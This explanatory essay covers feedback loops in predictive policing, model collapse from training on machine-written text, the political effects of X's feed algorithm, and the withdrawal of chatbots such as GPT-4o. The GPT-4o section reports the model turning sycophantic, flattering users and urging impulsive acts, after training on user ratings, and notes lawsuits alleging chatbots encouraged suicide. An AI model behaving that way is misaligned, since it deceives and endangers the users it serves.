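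A small difference in true crime rates leads to a different error. Suppose a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52 percent of them to B, but the urn model eventually sends all of them there. If A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, A's 600 patrols find 60 more and B's 400 find 44 more. A's record grows by 100 percent and B's by 110 percent, and B's record keeps growing faster at every later stage.

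From these starting counts, with one patrol a day, B's record would take roughly 180 years to catch up with A's, and until then A would get most of the patrols despite having less crime. Patrols shift towards the higher-crime district faster when they find more crime or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and a 1 percent daily chance that each old record would disappear. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, which should have received 56.7 percent.

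Reports from the public weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, B's final share in the example is 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. For the two Oakland districts, the same formula gives the first district a share of about 60 percent, compared with the correct 56.7. But these figures assume that people everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

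### Correcting for where police look

One repair is to count a smaller share of the crimes found in the district that gets more patrols. After each find, the software picks an existing record at random and adds the new one only if the record it picked comes from the other district. If district A has 60 percent of the records and district B has the rest, the software keeps 40 percent of the finds from A and 60 percent of those from B.

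| Average result of 1,000 patrols, with shares held at 60 and 40 percent | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Finds if both rates are 10 percent | 60 | 40 |
| Finds counted after correction | 24 | 24 |
| Finds if B's rate is 11 percent | 60 | 44 |
| Finds counted after correction | 24 | 26.4 |

The extra visits to A and the lower chance of counting its finds cancel out. The counted finds therefore match the true rates, and as they accumulate, B's share of the patrols approaches 50 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Another option is to keep every find but divide each district's total by its share of patrols. With equal rates, A's 60 finds and B's 40 then both count as 100. Survey statisticians do the same when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

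The correction dilutes the old records but does not remove them. With equal rates, A's share would take about 18,000 patrols to fall from 60 to 51 percent. Giving old records less weight would speed this up. Without the correction, discarding the old records would achieve little, because the new ones would be skewed too.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, by filtering its input data. In 300 simulated one-year runs, forecasts from unfiltered data swung widely and did not settle at the correct division of patrols, while forecasts from filtered data fluctuated around it.

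The filter adjusts for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. If officers in A stop twice as many people per visit as officers in B, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A.

### Evidence from real deployments

The best evidence against added bias comes from a randomized trial of the forecasting method behind PredPol, which ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, selected at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests and about twice as much crime as the analysts' areas. They had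 a similar number of arrests per crime in two divisions and fewer in the third.

This result applies to a model that used reported burglaries and car crimes. Brantingham and colleagues warn that forecasts based on arrests, or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue, could turn out worse. They also could not tell whether arrests under either method were biased to begin with. Because the two methods alternated daily, the trial could detect an immediate effect but not a gap that builds up over years. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, noted in a 2026 review that several of the researchers who wrote the trial's first analysis had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and Mohler worked on both analyses.

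Patrols in Los Angeles may also have been too brief for officers to record much crime. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reported in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) that officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol's target areas in January 2019, and that 74 percent lasted less than a minute. By then the department used PredPol only for vehicle crimes, which victims usually report. The feedback loop was therefore probably much weaker than in the Oakland simulation, which concerned drug crime.

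Another Los Angeles program, LASER, had a loop in its scoring rules. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, violent crime and gun arrests, plus one point for each recent "quality police contact". Each area had a list of at least 12 "chronic offenders", and officers received bulletins encouraging them to seek these people out. A resulting contact could add another point to a person's score and help keep them on the list. But the inspector general found that most people on the lists had few or no contacts with police, often because officers could not find them.

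*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily, and it could change direction when the pattern of reported crime changed. The models also responded differently to the feedback loop. A department would therefore have to measure the effect of its own system rather than assume the Oakland result applies.

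### Chicago's risk scores

From 2012, the Chicago Police Department scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, nearly 400,000 people by July 2018. Gunshot victims whom police had never arrested did not get a score. Arrests could raise a score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person.

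A high score could attract more police attention. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported that police used the scores to choose people for targeted busts. An arrest in one of these busts could raise a person's next score. The R Street Institute cites an evaluation of the first version by the research organisation RAND, which found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot.

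The department ended the program on 1 November 2019. The R Street Institute attributes this to the inspector general's criticisms, which included unreliable scores, poor training and weak access controls. Funding may have mattered as much, because the federal grants had ended in September and the department had made no plan to pay for the models afterwards.

The model's scores stayed in circulation after it was withdrawn. Officers had been writing them into arrest reports since 2015, and other agencies could read those reports. The county sheriff's office had access under a data-sharing agreement, prosecutors received some scores with case records, and emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a victim or suspect had a score. Senior police staff had nevertheless told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

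The scores had also created false impressions. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but only 16 percent were listed as confirmed members in the department's data.

The inspector general recommended five steps to close the program properly:

1. Remove references to the models from police orders.
2. Delete the scores from police databases.
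3. Tell the relevant staff that the program has ended.
4. End outside agencies' access, including indirect access through emails.
5. Check whether officers' other ways of identifying people at risk actually work.

These steps address the scores but not the decisions that police and prosecutors had already based on them. For example, people who received a warning visit because of a score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The visits continued after the models ended, using referrals from other sources.

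Sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, repeatedly visited the homes of people, including children, whom an algorithm had flagged as likely offenders. The R Street Institute reports that in a 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office acknowledged violating residents' constitutional rights, paid $105,000 to four of them and agreed never to run a similar program.

### Los Angeles and the successors to PredPol

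The Los Angeles Police Department ended LASER in April 2019 and PredPol a year later. BuzzFeed News reported that Chief Michel Moore attributed the end of PredPol to the budget crisis during the COVID-19 pandemic, while an activist group credited its own campaign. Cost is at best a partial explanation, because the inspector general had found in 2019 that the department was getting the software free, apart from some indirect costs. The inspector general also could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime.

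Neither explanation gave the department a reason to examine the records its programs had influenced. The department also had no rule on how long to keep LASER's bulletins about "chronic offenders", and many were already unavailable when the inspector general asked for them. People on the lists could therefore have trouble finding out what officers had read about them.

The department replaced the programs with Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing, a strategy described in an official guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). The strategy holds local commanders accountable for public trust as well as crime figures, but it still uses crime reports to direct police to particular places. The Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD’s data-driven policing programs* calls the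 strategy a repackaging of the old tools.

Outsiders now have less data to judge by. In June 2026, SpotCrime (2026), a crime-mapping company with a commercial interest in the data, reported that the LAPD had removed block-level locations from its public crime records while changing computer systems. LAist's *LAPD refuses to release crime map records* reports that the department also withheld crime-map records, saying they could cause "public panic".

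Stand-alone crime forecasting products have become less common, but forecasting continues inside larger systems. The R Street Institute reports that SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over the customers of Geolitica (formerly PredPol) and now includes forecasting in a wider set of products. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) reports that Palantir has marketed its Gotham platform to police as a way to pinpoint likely crime locations. A September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive cites a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and tell local police which drivers to stop.

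Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but forecasts about places can fall outside that ban.

### Models trained on machine-generated text

Language models can also contaminate their own training data. People publish text that a model wrote, and developers later collect it from the web to train new models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises their finding that a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses the range of the original material and ends up producing uniform, often meaningless text.

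Rare facts are the most likely to disappear when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those documents contains the fact. If that happens and the developer has discarded the original documents, the fact is permanently lost, much as crime disappears from the records of a district that police no longer patrol.

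Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding the machine-written text to it. To see why this helps, suppose a model learns only the average length of a sentence from 1,000 documents, then writes 1,000 more around that average. Call the model's expected squared error 1. If each new model learns only from the previous model's documents, every round adds another 1, so the error reaches 10 after ten rounds.

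If the developer keeps all the documents, the newest batch is a tenth of the data by the tenth round. Its random error shifts the average by a tenth as much and adds 1/100 to the squared error. The total squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which comes to 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

Whether this counts as preventing collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Ten batches of human-written documents would reduce the error to 0.1, so the error with mixed data is still more than 15 times higher. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar split among theorists. Some prove that training stays stable if the first model is accurate and the share of real data remains high, while others argue that keeping old data only delays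 collapse.

Recent studies agree that real data helps, but they give no single safe amount. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But in an experiment on diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, errors still accumulated with 10 percent fresh data (*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, 2026).

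Developers usually keep their original data, so complete replacement is a worst case. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic case in which new human-written data keeps arriving but makes up a shrinking share of the total. It measures how many rounds of training pass before performance falls below a set level.

### Cleaning the data and retraining the model

Repairing either loop requires some data that the model did not influence. For language models, developers can keep dated archives from before machine-written text became common. Old records are less useful to police, because they reflect where people chose to patrol before the software arrived. A department could instead send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places and use their findings to estimate crime rates. This would take officers away from places where the department expects more crime and expose people elsewhere to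 extra stops.

Data collected after a model is in use needs a record of its origin. Machine-written text on the web can be impossible to distinguish from human writing, so developers need to record where each document came from and when they collected it. For each crime, police need to record whether the public reported it or an officer discovered it, whether a forecast sent the officer there, and how much time patrols spent in the area.

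In Los Angeles, such records were unreliable. The police department had two systems for measuring the time officers spent in PredPol's target areas. In the Devonshire area, the first recorded 3,877 hours and the second 901. In Harbor, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. A correction that divided the number of crimes officers found by patrol time would differ by a factor of about four in Devonshire and 41 in Harbor, depending on which system the department used.

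Once an operator knows which data is contaminated, it can delete or reweight that data and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model with less computation. One method divides the data into parts, for example 20, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's record, the operator has to retrain only one model. After a feedback loop, this method saves little computation because the contaminated records are probably spread across all 20 parts. Other methods adjust the trained model directly, but it is hard to verify that they have removed all of the data's influence.

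Unlearning also leaves the source records unchanged. If a police department removes a wrongful arrest from its model but not from its database, the next round of training will put the arrest back. The department therefore has to correct the database first, along with any copies that other agencies use for their own decisions.

Deleting everything could leave people without the old scores they need to prove that they were harmed. People whom a welfare agency wrongly flagged as fraudsters would need their scores for the same reason. A police department could instead move the scores to a sealed archive that auditors and the people concerned can search but officers cannot.

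## Switching off the feed algorithm on X

A police department can seal or delete the scores a model produced. Some effects of a social media algorithm are harder to remove because they are users' own choices about which accounts to follow.

X, formerly Twitter, has two feeds. The algorithmic feed, "For you", selects and orders posts, including some from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological feed, "Following", shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A loop can start when the algorithm shows someone a post from an unfamiliar account and the person follows that account. Its posts can then appear in either feed.

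Users can easily turn off X's feed algorithm by switching to the chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether switching also reverses the algorithm's effect on political opinions.

### The 2023 experiment

The polling firm YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and 4,965 completed a second one about seven weeks later. At the start, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the rest used the chronological feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 for keeping to it and returning for the second survey.

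In the second survey, 85 percent of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some ran a browser extension that recorded their actual setting, and 89 percent of them were on the assigned feed. The extension recorded the setting only at the moment they ran it, so for the weeks in between the researchers relied on what participants told them. The main results compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. Adjusting for those who didn't made little difference.

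The table shows the four groups at the end of the experiment, in percent.

| | Stayed on chronological | Moved to algorithmic | Moved to chronological | Stayed on algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Have no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
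| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The sizes of these effects are uncertain; the 95 percent range for the Trump question, for example, is 0.8 to 10.2 points.

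Moving people off the algorithm changed each of these answers by about one point or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were towards the other party. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

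One significant result and one insignificant result do not prove that two effects differ. On the Trump question, the published figures imply a range of about −3.6 to +1.6 points for people who left the algorithm. That excludes a reversal of 5.5 points but not a smaller one, and the original effect may also have been smaller than that. An index that combines all the questions on policy and current events provides clearer evidence. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations when people moved to the algorithm. A full reversal would have lowered it by 0.12 when they left, but it rose by 0.02, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

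### Followed accounts as a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts help explain the gap. In posts collected through the browser extension, conservative content made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Political activists' share was also higher in the algorithmic feed (27.3 against 21.5 percent), while news organisations' share was lower (11.3 against 26.7 percent). In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds using 1,120 accounts run by AI agents and reported that X's algorithm still favoured right-leaning posts in November 2024.

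About half of the participants in the 2023 experiment let the researchers see which accounts they followed. People who had moved to the algorithm followed more conservative activists than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who had left the algorithm followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had stayed on it.

The researchers then looked at the posts people saw, or would have seen, in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The algorithm does not select these posts, so any difference should come from whom people follow. Conservative accounts' share of the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had moved to the algorithm than for people who had never moved. This is good evidence that seven weeks on the algorithm can change a later chronological feed, although only a small subset of participants supplied the data.

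### Nobody switched on and then off

The experiment does not show that the people whose opinions shifted would have kept their new opinions after leaving the algorithm. Those who switched it on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and none of them later switched it off. Nature Asia nevertheless reported that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", and the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says that followed accounts explain the asymmetry, whereas the paper says only that they help explain it. Hysteresis, as in a polluted lake, is plausible, but establishing it would require following the same users as they switch the algorithm on and then off.

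The two sets of users may react differently. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences, and the results held. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react strongly to it.

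Because the algorithm was the default, many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before. If the algorithm's effects were permanent, these people should already have shown them when the experiment began. Perhaps their earlier exposure was brief, the algorithm was different then, or its effects had faded. If the effects had faded, the algorithm's influence is less durable than the experiment suggests.

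Opinions may also last without reinforcement from followed accounts. Someone who has come to distrust the Trump investigations may go on distrusting them for months, whatever the feed shows. The algorithm may also still influence people on a chronological feed indirectly, because they see posts by friends who use the algorithmic feed.

An experiment on users who start on the chronological feed could separate these explanations:

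| Group | Weeks 1 to 7 | Weeks 8 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Chronological feed | Chronological feed |
| Algorithm throughout | Algorithmic feed | Algorithmic feed |
| Rollback | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
| Rollback and reset | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed, without the accounts followed in weeks 1 to 7 |

Suppose that opinions shift in the first seven weeks and that the shift lasts in the group that stays on the algorithm. If opinions in the rollback group return to the control group's level, switching off the algorithm works, and the 2023 asymmetry probably came from differences between users. If they return only in the reset group, followed accounts are sustaining the shift. If they return in neither group, the new opinions persist on their own or through some other channel, and a reset would not help, at least within seven weeks.

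An experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues contacted more than 13,000 people and ended up with only 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, so the larger experiment might require contacting nearly 50,000. X could run it much more easily, but outsiders would then depend on the company's cooperation.

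### The Meta and reranking experiments

An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found that switching off the algorithm did not change opinions. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, during the 2020 US election. They moved some users to a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

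People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. These changes might have had opposite effects on their attitudes.

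A later experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) kept participants on the algorithmic feed but used a browser extension to reorder it during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

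The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group ended up 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw 23 percent more ended up 2.5 points colder. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it did not measure whether the change lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the final one.

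These three results are compatible, because the experiments changed different things:

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political opinions | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithm off | No significant change | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | Moved to the right | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | No significant change | No significant change |
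| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | Not a main outcome | Fell or rose with exposure |

Users in the Meta experiment had already been on the algorithm, so they resemble the X users who switched it off. They may also have kept following accounts that the algorithm had suggested. But Meta's algorithms may never have pushed opinions in one direction, in which case there was nothing to reverse. The Meta experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it had no group that switched the algorithm on. The reranking experiment targeted hostile posts directly, whereas switching feeds changes many kinds of content at once. The effect of reranking on feelings may also fade quickly, so a survey after seven weeks could miss a similar effect from switching feeds.

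Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, also calls the X and Meta results complementary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks algorithms that maximise engagement may amplify different political views on different platforms.

Switching the algorithm off for everyone might have effects that none of these experiments could detect, because they only changed the feeds of scattered individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and simulates a chronological feed for all users. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped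 more. The model predicts whose posts people share, not their opinions. Even so, a platform that judged the change only by opinion surveys could overlook an improvement in public debate.

### Would resetting followed accounts work?

If followed accounts do keep the algorithm's effects going, waiting for users to unfollow them would take a long time. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, 2024) tracked people who followed accounts that had shared false health claims on Twitter. Each month, they unfollowed only 0.52 percent of these accounts. At that rate, they would still follow 94 percent after a year and would take about 11 years to unfollow half. People may unfollow political activists faster, but the study gives little reason to expect the effects to fade on their own.

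*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* comes closest to testing a reset. In two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 participants, the researchers gave Twitter users incentives to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Participants were also more satisfied with their feeds and used them no less. But the experiments targeted partisan accounts regardless of how people had found them. They also reduced hostility, which X's algorithm had not measurably increased in 2023. No one has tested whether a reset would reverse the shift in policy opinions.

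Adding better accounts seems less promising than removing harmful ones. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed 28,582 X users who followed spreaders of health misinformation an advertisement encouraging them to also follow a health institution or health influencer. So few users clicked that the researchers judged the method not cost-effective.

A platform can also remove the accounts that people follow. Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024) reports that their followers, who had previously shared more links to misinformation than other users, then shared fewer than average. The attack may also have changed what people posted, so the suspensions may not explain all of the change. Suspensions also silenced the account holders, which is much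 harsher than editing one user's follow list.

Hiding posts is easier to reverse than unfollowing accounts. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used an app to hide politicians' posts from people's X timelines and found that this made users less susceptible to misinformation. For a few weeks, a platform could hide posts from accounts that a user had found through the algorithm, then let the user decide whether to unfollow them.

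Users who return to the algorithmic feed may need a second reset, because the recommender also learns from their behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The recommender learned from how people responded, and their engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. If X cleared the list of accounts a user follows but kept what its algorithm had learned about that user, the algorithm might soon recommend the same accounts again.

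### Who may change the list

A platform cannot easily tell which follows to undo. In the 2023 experiment, 11.7 percent of people who moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm therefore accounted for only about a third of the followers in the first group, and nobody can say which ones. Removing conservative accounts from everyone's list would override a choice that about two thirds of these followers would have made anyway. It would also be a political act, because it would shrink one side's audience.

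A fairer method would be for X to list all the accounts, whatever their politics, that a user followed after seeing them in the algorithmic feed, and ask the user which ones to keep. Some users will be glad they found these accounts, and X has no good reason to take them away. Many people would probably ignore the request, though, as most ignored the health advertisements. The successful unfollowing experiments offered incentives to people who had agreed to take part.

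The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, as Pisani and colleagues note. A chronological feed meets this requirement, but it still consists of posts from followed accounts. Users therefore have a right to switch off the algorithm, but doing so may not remove the accounts it led them to follow.

Opinions are even harder to treat as damage to be repaired. Neither a platform nor a government should set a target for how many people approve of Zelensky, as a lake manager can for phosphorus. A legitimate repair could be to show people how the algorithm shaped their feed, make the feed easy to change, and leave them to form their own views. X did not need each user's agreement to make the algorithmic feed the default, but it should ask users before resetting the accounts they follow, because a reset would delete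 choices they made.

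## Withdrawing chatbots that people are attached to

The company that runs a chatbot can change it or switch it off for everyone at once, so people attached to it can lose it altogether. Withdrawing a chatbot can therefore itself do harm, even when the company has a good reason. By contrast, a user of X who turns off the feed algorithm still has the accounts it led them to follow.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, in 2025 and again in 2026. In China, three large technology companies closed their services for building AI companions in the summer of 2026, when new rules came into force.

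### How user ratings made GPT-4o more agreeable

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering one scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI thinks the new signal from user ratings similarly weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

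The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users' ratings of these answers could have trained the next version to be even more agreeable. OpenAI removed the update before that could happen, so the evidence covers only one round of the loop. The company called its explanation of the sycophancy an early assessment and thought that other changes in the update, such as better use of memory, might have contributed.

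The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation). This change quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the reaction of a small group of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that has learned to please its raters is likely to pass. A staged release has the same weakness if the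 operator judges each stage by user approval.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Both statements describe repairs to the model and its testing, but not any attempt to find or help people who had acted on the model's bad advice.

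### Removal, return and retirement

The rollback removed one version of GPT-4o but left the model in service. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now offered more warmth and choice of style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

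That share is small partly because most people could no longer choose the model. OpenAI did not say how many people that was, but 0.1 percent of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. The figure also doesn't measure how much they relied on GPT-4o.

Software developers could still use a version of the model after the withdrawal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI removed the latest version from its developer service on 17 February but kept a fixed version from November 2024.

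### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them into ten categories, with high agreement. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, with both figures including the 6 percent that did both. Some users had given the model a name, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye.

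The percentages are shares of posts, which came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each. They do not show what share of the protesters felt attached to the model, and they are even weaker evidence about users who never posted. People may also exaggerate their grief or anger in public.

Lai then used word lists to test what turned complaints into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use language about grief. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 16 demanded rights, but Lai considers this sample too small for a firm conclusion. The two word lists did not overlap, but Lai's definition of rights language included talk of choice and consent, so part of the link may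 come from the definitions.

Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified them using written rules. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28 percent said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2 percent of all posts with enough text to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

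A replacement may disappoint people if it lacks the old model's character. According to an OpenAI developer cited in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, a model's personality depends partly on chance events in training, so OpenAI could not reproduce GPT-4o's character in a new model.

The number of posts peaked around the final removal in February, although users had received two weeks' notice and had kept the model for six extra months. The delay may still have helped. By February the protesters were better organised, and the success of the first protest gave them a reason to try again. There was also no similar group of users who lost the model for good in August to compare them with.

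### The lawsuits

Other people went to court over harm they say GPT-4o caused. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the model encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether GPT-4o caused any of these deaths.

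Raine died about two weeks before the sycophantic update. The April rollback can at most have undone the harm that the update added, and if his parents' allegations are true, it returned users to a model that was already dangerous.

A similar case concerned Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) summarises allegations, made after a 14-year-old user's suicide, that the service encouraged emotional dependence and lacked safeguards for vulnerable users. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle, which does not establish that the allegations were true.

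### China's rules on humanlike AI

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued interim rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules apply to services offered to the public in China that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

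Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- Services may not act as virtual partners or relatives for minors.
- They may not cater to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships.
- They may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions.
- If a user seems to be over-reliant or addicted, the platform must send a reminder about overuse every two hours.

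Customer service bots, workplace assistants and tools for looking up information are exempt, as long as they avoid sustained emotional interaction.

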